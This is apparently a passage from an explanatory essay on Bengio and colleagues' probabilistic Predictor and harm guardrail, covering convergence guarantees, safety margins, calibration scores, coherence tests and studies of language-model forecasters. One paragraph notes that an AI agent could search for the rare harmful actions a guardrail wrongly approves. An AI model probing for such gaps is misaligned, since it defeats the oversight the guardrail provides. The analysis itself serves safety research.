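The products add up to 0.954, so the risk of failure is about 4.6%. With 20 latent statements there would be more than a million cases, so the Predictor samples truth values instead of listing every case. In this example, 100 samples would give a standard error of about 0.011, and reducing it to 0.001 would take about 11,400 samples.

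The two latent statements leave out the wind, the temperature and much else, but the calculation still accounts for these because the 0.99 in the first row is supposed to be an average over everything the row doesn't mention. If Q matched the posterior exactly, the answer would be the same with any choice of latent statements, or with none. The Predictor's conditional probabilities thus take the place of the intractable sum, and training has to make them accurate.

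The Explainer can help when the Predictor answers the smaller questions more accurately than the original one. For instance, the Predictor's direct answer might be 99% because bridges with good reports rarely fail, and asking about corrosion could correct that. But the inspector might have examined the wrong bridge. If the Explainer never proposes this possibility and the Predictor's estimates also leave it out, the average will miss it, just as a sampler can miss most of the ways a glass breaks.

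In 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared the search for good theories to looking for every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter. They suggested starting the system with all existing scientific theories, and accepted that better ones might remain undiscovered.

### What is proved and what is assumed

The 2026 paper has both formal proofs and informal arguments, and the case for accurate probabilities depends on both.

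| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior is the only Predictor with J = 0 | Required of the objective |
| At least one available theory is correct | Required |
| The Predictor interprets statements as people intend | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| Q converges to the posterior on the queries people ask | Assumed |
| Unjustified confidence becomes rare | Proved from convergence |
| Threshold decisions work with a safety margin | Argued from convergence |

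Convergence means that the share of queries on which Q differs noticeably from the posterior falls to zero as training continues. A training objective with the right minimum does not guarantee this, since training may never get close to that minimum.

Bengio and colleagues prove that convergence implies a property they call *epistemic caution*. For a tolerance of 2%, a failure is a query for which the Predictor answers below 1% while the posterior is above 2%, or above 99% while the posterior is below 98%. Any such answer is off by more than one percentage point, and convergence makes errors of that size rare.

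The result covers only a share of queries, so it allows bad errors on a few. An AI agent that searches for harmful actions the guardrail will approve could find those few far more often than an ordinary user would. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their guarantees.

Suppose a guardrail should allow an action only if the posterior probability of harm is below 0.01. If Q is never more than δ = 0.004 away from the posterior, the guardrail can safely allow any action for which Q is below 0.006. When Q is 0.008, the posterior could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.012, so the guardrail blocks the action. If δ were 0.01 or more, it would have to block every action.

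The rule requires a value for δ. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this error to future work, but in their 2025 paper they suggest using existing methods that estimate how wrong a trained network is likely to be. Sampling error counts as well. With 100 samples, the average over cables and trucks had a standard error larger than the whole 0.01 limit.

The guardrail defined in the 2026 paper is even more demanding. It blocks an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much compared with withholding it. Suppose the posterior probability of harm is 0.002 with release and 0.001 without, an increase of 0.69 in log-odds. If each estimate can be off by 0.0005, the measured increase could be anything from 0 to 1.6. For rare harms, then, the errors have to be small relative to the probabilities, not just in absolute terms.

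Publishing an answer can change the probability of the event. Suppose drivers avoid a road when they expect a traffic jam, so announcing a probability q of a jam makes the true probability 0.8 − 0.6q. Announcing q = 0.8 would make the true probability 0.32, and only q = 0.5 would still be correct after publication. Bengio and colleagues want the software around the Predictor to look for values that stay correct once published, though some questions have several and others have none.

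### Close to the posterior, far from the truth

The convergence assumption concerns how close Q is to the posterior, but the posterior can itself be wrong. Suppose 50 bridges of a new design have all held. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability that the next bridge fails is 1/52, or 1.9%. A more optimistic prior, equivalent to starting from the same assumption and then seeing 99 other such bridges hold, gives 1/151, or 0.7%.

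With a limit of 1%, a Predictor using the first prior would block the next bridge, and one using the second would approve it. The true failure rate might be 3% in either case, so a Predictor could match its posterior perfectly and still approve a bridge that is too dangerous.

More computing power can bring Q closer to the posterior, but getting the posterior closer to the truth takes more data or a better prior. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if it reports the posterior without trying to influence anyone, and they accept that an honest answer may be wrong because of too little data, a bad prior or a set of theories that doesn't include the right one.

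### Three places for an energy-based model

A developer could add an energy-based model of video as a source of representations. The model would turn a recording into a list of numbers, which the Predictor would receive as part of the context x. This fits the rules of contextualization fairly well, because a program's output counts as a fact. The recorded fact would be that a certain network produced these numbers when run on a certain recording.

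Like an answer network, the Predictor needs a representation that preserves the information that determines the answer, and enough questions with known outcomes. Bengio and colleagues do not want the Predictor to start from a pre-trained language model, because their guarantees depend on training with contextualized data. A frozen video network that only supplies inputs would not change the form of the Predictor's own training data.

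The energy-based model could also act as a simulator. A separate program would sample futures from it, count those in which the bridge fails, and pass the count to the Predictor as evidence. The Predictor's probability could still differ from the simulator's percentage.

Suppose that 2% of bridges fail, and that the simulator shows frequent failures for 90% of the bridges that will fail and for 10% of those that will hold. When the simulator shows frequent failures for a bridge, the probability that it will fail is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%, even if it failed in most of the simulated videos. A wrong temperature does limited harm here, as long as the simulator's results differ between safe and unsafe bridges and the Predictor's estimate of their reliability is accurate.

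This use requires a practical way to sample from the energies, a way to recognize a failure in each video, and enough past runs with known outcomes to learn the 90% and 10% probabilities. Bengio and colleagues allow such tools if they reduce the Predictor's error on the current question and the Predictor uses their outputs only as information to condition on. They also forbid using the tool calls to train the Predictor to influence the world.

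The most ambitious option is to treat the energy-based model as one of the theories. Its posterior probability then depends on its partition function, which brings all the difficulties of comparing unnormalized theories. The model also differs in form from the theories in the 2026 design, which are programs that produce outcomes from causes and random bits, because it only scores finished outcomes.

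A developer could close that gap with a Markov chain that starts from a fixed video and makes 10,000 random changes. The chain is a program driven by random bits, so the probabilities of its possible final videos add to one. But the probability of one particular recording is now a sum over every sequence of random bits that could have produced it, which makes the theory hard to score even though it is easy to run. If 10,000 changes are too few, the chain's probabilities also differ from those the energies imply.

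The 2025 design allows for theories that are hard to score, because the inference machine can estimate their likelihoods. Bengio and colleagues expect these estimates to be too low when inference under a theory takes a lot of computation, so the system would tend to favor theories that need less. Their example is chemistry, which is less general than quantum physics but much more practical for large molecules. The system could disfavor an energy-based video model for the same reason, even if the model described the recordings well.

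Length also counts against a trained network, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a theory of last resort because describing one takes so many bits. To offset this, a network with a billion-bit description has to predict the data better than a very short rival by about a billion bits in total. The one-second clip discussed earlier contains 524,288 bits, so a network that saved 1% of them on every clip would make up the difference after about 190,000 clips, or 53 hours of video. Showing that it had done so would again require its likelihoods.

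### Evidence and criticism so far

Neither paper reports an experiment with a trained Predictor, and the 2026 paper lists empirical tests of contextualization and epistemic caution as future work. Fornasiere and colleagues write that the work is under way and that they are evaluating each component at increasing scale. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components. Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* still describes a system under construction.

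Bengio and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the Predictor's probabilities for factual statements might be poor, because most text outside mathematics and science consists of communication acts. The Predictor would see many records of what people said about politics or illness, but few confirmed facts about them. They reply that the truth of each claim always appears among the latent statements, so the Predictor gets practice in estimating it. They also expect one underlying fact to explain many reports more simply than a separate explanation for each. They describe these points as premises that need testing. That seems right, since a widely shared mistake can also explain many reports.

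Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, criticizes the 2025 design for not explicitly defining what its world model covers. Worden believes Bengio intends it to include people's social and mental lives, and argues that a guardrail needs this because much of the harm AI can do is social. The 2026 version partly addresses this criticism, since its statements can be about anything ordinary language can describe, including a person's intentions. However, the probabilities it assigns to such statements may still be inaccurate.

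Worden's broader objection applies to any Predictor built from a neural network. Worden compares a large neural network to a program that multiplies numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, Worden argues, we know only that it works in those 120 cases. The network is similar because nobody has a manageable theory of how it turns inputs into outputs. Worden therefore wants world models to consist of symbolic AI or conventional software.

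This is too pessimistic about tests chosen at random, since a program that was wrong in more than 2.5% of cases would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 120. But the objection is serious for a guardrail, which has to detect harms that occur in far fewer than 2.5% of cases and assess actions unlike any in the tests. Worden's remedy also has a problem, because conventional software that predicts how people will behave looks at least as hard to build as a well-calibrated network.

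## Checking the answers one by one and against each other

Each of Worden's 120 tests has a right answer. A probability is harder to test, because 70% is compatible with either outcome. Developers can still judge many probabilities together by comparing them with what happened, and they can check whether the answers contradict each other.

### Comparing answers with outcomes

The tester needs resolved questions that were not used to train the system or fit its temperature. The tester then groups the answers by stated probability and finds the share of propositions in each group that proved true. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers.

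| Stated probability | Answers | Proved true | Share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 60 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 170 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.05, or five percentage points.

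Some of the gap between the stated probability and the observed share may be chance. If 0.7 were exactly right, the share in a group of 200 would have a standard error of 0.032, so a gap of 0.10 is probably real. In a group of 20, the standard error would be 0.10, and chance could easily produce the same gap. Because every gap counts as positive, chance errors don't cancel. Even a perfectly calibrated system therefore usually scores above zero, and small groups make a system look worse calibrated than it is.

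The score also misses a lot. Like the forecaster who says "30%" every morning, a system that always gave the example's overall share, 41%, would have a calibration error of zero. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) add in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a system can be calibrated on a whole set of questions and badly wrong on parts of it. Suppose it gives 100 steel bridges and 100 wooden ones a 70% chance of holding, and 90 of the steel bridges and 50 of the wooden ones hold. The overall share is exactly 70%, but the answer was off by 20 points for each material. Scoring each material separately would expose the error, but only if the tester thinks to divide the bridges that way.

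The *Brier score* also penalizes uninformative answers. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the proposition proved true and 0 if false, so lower scores are better. The system in the table scores 0.170, while always answering 41% scores 0.242. Of the 0.170, only 0.0035 comes from the gaps, and the other 0.1665 comes from the mixture of true and false propositions within each group. Assigning different probabilities to the groups cannot reduce this second part.

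Log loss also rewards informative answers, and it is much more sensitive than the Brier score to mistakes about rare events. Suppose accidents happen in 1% of cases and a system gives them a probability of 0.1%. Its Brier score is less than 1% worse than if it had answered 1%, but its log loss is 25% worse, at 0.070 instead of 0.056. The calibration error is only 0.009, but that is enough to put the estimate below a guardrail's limit of 0.5% when the true rate is above it.

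### How many trials a rare event needs

If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance that n independent trials pass without it is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001, this falls to 5% at n = 2,995, so a tester needs about 3,000 trials without the event to say with 95% confidence that its probability is below 0.001. If the event occurs once, the tester needs about 4,700 trials instead. When the event never occurs, n trials give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, so a limit of 0.0001 takes about 30,000 trials.

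A safe system can easily fail such a test. If the true probability of the event is 0.0005, half the limit, the system has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without the event.

The limit also applies only to the average failure rate over the trials. Suppose 1% of cranes have a defect that makes them fail in 5% of lifts, and the others never fail. The average failure rate is 0.0005, which is within a limit of 0.001, but the defective cranes fail at 50 times that limit. Random trials are similarly weak evidence about the few requests an adversary would choose.

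### Answers that cannot all be right

Checking answers against each other requires no outcomes. Suppose two cables support a bridge, and a system gives these probabilities:

- The east cable lasts the year (A): 0.7
- The west cable lasts the year (B): 0.6
- Both cables last the year (A and B): 0.2

Each answer is normalized, with 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 for the corresponding "no". But the probability that at least one cable lasts is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), which comes to 1.1. P(A and B) has to be at least 0.3 to keep that probability from exceeding one, and it can't exceed 0.6, the smaller of P(A) and P(B).

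A set of answers is *coherent* if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if the stated probabilities are used as prices for bets, they are incoherent exactly when somebody can combine the bets to make a guaranteed profit. Such a combination is called a *Dutch book*.

A ticket pays €1 if its statement proves true. A bettor sells the system a ticket on A for €0.70 and one on B for €0.60, and buys a ticket on "A and B" from it for €0.20. This leaves the bettor with €1.10. The bettor then owes a net €1 if A, B or both prove true, and nothing if neither does, so the bettor always makes at least €0.10.

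*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes measuring incoherence by the guaranteed profit per unit staked, which in the example is 0.10 / 3, or 0.033. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) shows that this number is also the size of the smallest repair. Here, moving each answer by 0.033, to 0.667, 0.567 and 0.233, makes the set coherent. If every change were smaller than 0.033, the set would still be incoherent.

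Answers counted from one batch of sampled futures always pass this test, provided that the program judges each future consistently. Each cable either lasts or breaks in every sampled video, so the counts are consistent with each other even if the videos are unrealistic. A network that computes each answer separately is not guaranteed to pass, and Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor's direct answers "potentially incoherent".

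### The sum over all cases returns

Any probabilities for twenty logically unrelated propositions are consistent with each other, because a distribution that treats the propositions as independent will match them. The probabilities can contradict each other when people also ask about combinations, such as "A and B".

To test such a set, we have to consider all 2^20 = 1,048,576 joint truth assignments, the ways in which the 20 propositions could be true or false together. The answers are coherent if we can divide a probability of one among the assignments so that, for each question, the probabilities of the assignments that make the answer "yes" add up to the stated probability. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities, can handle a million assignments, but 300 propositions have about 2 × 10^90.

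Asking only yes-or-no questions avoids a sum over all futures for each answer. But checking whether the answers are consistent with each other requires a similar sum, because a joint truth assignment is a coarse description of a future.

Computer scientists call this problem *probabilistic satisfiability*. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) traces it to the nineteenth-century logician George Boole and reports that it is NP-complete, even for some kinds of formula whose ordinary satisfiability is easy to decide. It is at least as hard as finding out whether a formula has a solution. For example, if a system gives a probability of 1 to both "A or B or C" and "not A or not B", its answers are coherent only if some assignment makes both statements true. A fast coherence test for all such sets would therefore also quickly determine whether any formula of this kind has a solution.

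Confirming that a set of answers is coherent can be much easier than finding a distribution that fits them. If any distribution fits k stated probabilities, there is one that uses at most k + 1 assignments, so 21 assignments are enough to prove that 20 answers are coherent. But those 21 have to be found among about a million possible assignments.

### Tests of AI forecasters

In practice, researchers test small families of linked questions. In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 broke simple rules such as the negation rule. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the tests to ten rules and a wider range of models. They took questions from forecasting websites and news articles, generated related questions, and asked the models for each probability separately.

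The table shows four of the rules. A violation counts if it is at least as bad as giving 50% to a statement and 60% to its negation. The violation rates are for o1-mini, an early reasoning model, on the website questions. The correlations are between forecasters' violations and their Brier scores, so a positive number means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Rule | Requirement | Violations by o1-mini | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
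|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for both wordings | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditioning | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The conditioning check was the best guide to accuracy, while the negation check was useless on the news questions. Some of the correlation between the checks and accuracy must reflect general ability, because error rates on a multiple-choice exam also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions.

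Newer models still give contradictory probabilities, some much more than others. Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about 14 linked events on the next trading day, each in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's 14 probabilities consistent typically required moving at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranked the models similarly (rank correlation 0.91).

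With GPT-OSS-120B, asking about all 14 events in one query almost eliminated the contradictions. Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. Irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made the contradictions worse. Users who ask one question at a time don't benefit from the joint query, so testing in separate sessions is more realistic.

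Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that is closer in form to the Predictor. Jev returns a probability for "yes" instead of text. They gave it 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. The sum of its probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from one by an average of 0.064, about five times what random variation between repeated calls would explain.

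Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. Exactly one label applies to each item, so the three probabilities should add up to 1 and average 1/3, but Jev's averaged 0.38. So the researchers could tell, without knowing the right label for any item, that Jev's probabilities were too high on average.

The researchers ran the same questions on Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, and scaled its values for "yes" and "no" to add to one for each question. This did not make the probabilities for a statement and its negation add to one. Their sum was off by 0.293 when the researchers read the probabilities from the model's first output word, and by 0.122 when the model wrote them out. With the first method, the model gave less than 50% to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

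### Two routes to the same answer

The Scientist AI can answer directly or by averaging over latent statements, and the two results should agree. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether current language models meet this requirement without the proposed training.

One item is about whether a textile plant will close. Three sources have reported on it, and their track records imply a 25.8% probability that one of them, a newspaper, is careful. The chance of closure is 11.4% if the newspaper is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. The overall chance is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate call and compared a model's direct answer for the overall chance with the total computed from its other answers.

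Across seven models, the average disagreement ranged from 0.08 log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, or about 2 to 9 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. All seven did well on simple normalization, with sums typically within 0.02 of one. For four models, some disagreement persisted across three wordings of the same question, so averaging over wordings would not remove it.

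The direct answer tended to be less accurate when the two routes disagreed more. For each model, its average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large on items where the routes differed by more than 0.5 log-odds as on items where they differed by at most 0.1. This is partly inevitable, because two different numbers can't both be right. But the size of the disagreement didn't show which answer was more accurate. Over all items, the average over latent statements was closer to the truth than the direct answer only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. An Explainer attached to one of these models would often have made its answer worse.

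Systems can also pass coherence tests for bad reasons. Matta and colleagues compared questions that take two steps with easier versions that supplied the result of the first step. A model should be at least as confident on the easier version. When they measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, a Qwen model broke this rule on 31% of questions. When the model stated its confidence in words, it broke the rule on only 4.9%, because it claimed to be nearly certain about almost everything. Its stated confidence was also very poorly calibrated.

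### Repairing the answers and training for coherence

Suppose a system gives 0.7 to "the bridge holds" and 0.5 to "the bridge fails". Subtracting 0.1 from each makes the pair coherent. If the bridge holds, the two squared errors add up to 0.34 before the repair and 0.32 after it. If the bridge fails, the sum falls from 0.74 to 0.72. The repair lowers the total error in either case, so coherence and accuracy are connected.

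But the guarantee covers only the total. If the bridge holds, changing the answer to "the bridge holds" from 0.7 to 0.6 made that answer worse. Paleka and colleagues tried similar repairs on GPT-4o-mini by generating related questions and adjusting the answers to fit. The forecasts became more consistent under the rules used for the repair, but neither their consistency under other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved.

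Training a model on outcomes can make its forecasts more consistent even when the reward doesn't measure consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions made from news articles, rewarding it for accuracy and a good Brier score. Training also made the model much more consistent on the tests Paleka and colleagues devised for long-term questions.

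Training for coherence alone would be a mistake, because a system can be coherent without being informative. Li and colleagues point out that a system can pass all their tests by giving each of three labels a probability of 1/3 and each negation 2/3, which conveys nothing about the item. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, therefore combines a penalty for contradictions with an ordinary loss on real data.

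It is less clear how much improving calibration also improves coherence. Matta and colleagues conclude that common ways of reducing calibration error do not remove the contradictions, but their results are more mixed. Asking LLaMA-3-8B to reason step by step reduced its calibration error by 22% and its conjunction error by 41%, but hardly changed its sensitivity to wording.

### Is local consistency enough?

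An engineer deciding whether to close a bridge may need consistent answers about only four propositions. These have 16 joint truth assignments, so an exact check takes almost no time. On this view, the hardness of probabilistic satisfiability doesn't matter for most decisions.

The argument works if the answers are precise enough for the decision. Suppose the engineer closes any bridge with more than a 5% risk of failure, and a system gives 3% to "the bridge fails" and 90% to "the bridge holds". The engineer would keep the bridge open based on the first answer but close it based on the second, which implies a 10% risk. A local check would catch this by asking both questions and requiring both answers to lead to the same decision.

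Jev would pass that check fairly often at a limit of 50%. It gave a statement and its negation probabilities on the same side of 50% in 32 of 480 pairs, so the wording would not have affected the decision in the other 93%. Jev would be of little use at a limit of 1%, because even for its most confident answers the two probabilities' sum differed from one by 0.018 on average, and none of its yes-or-no answers in the study was below 0.01.

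Local consistency also doesn't make an answer right. Suppose a plant has three valves, each either open or closed. For each pair of valves, a system gives a 90% probability that the two are in different positions. Any two of these answers are compatible. But with only two possible positions, at least two of the valves must match, so at most two of the three statements can be true at once, and the three probabilities can't add up to more than 2. They add up to 2.7, so at least one answer is too high by 23 percentage points or more.

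An operator who needs only the first answer would never notice and might rely on the wrong one. Similarly, in Potash's results, even where a model's two routes agreed to within 0.1 log-odds, its direct answers were off by 0.21 to 0.41 on average. A small coherent set is enough to stop a decision from depending on the question's wording. But the quality of the decision also depends on calibration for that kind of question, which we can test only against outcomes.

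### Finding the cause of a failed check

Several faults can produce similar gaps between answers and outcomes. It makes sense to check first for a shift (a change in conditions between training and use), because the other comparisons with outcomes need recordings from the conditions of use.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Small gaps on old cases, large gaps on new ones | Shift | Score cases separately by date, place and type of question. The gaps should appear where conditions changed. |
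| Answers too extreme or too cautious on every kind of question | Wrong temperature | Recompute the totals at other temperatures. A single value should remove the gaps on fresh questions of every kind. |
| One answer too probable when the other can come true in many unfamiliar ways | Missed futures | Compute how likely the sampler is to generate recorded outcomes. Many will have a probability close to zero. |
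| Good calibration, but answers close to the overall frequency | Poor representation | Train another answer network on the raw recordings. A much better Brier score means that the representation left out useful information. |
| Linked answers that contradict each other | Answers computed separately | Count all the answers from one batch of sampled futures. The contradictions should disappear. |
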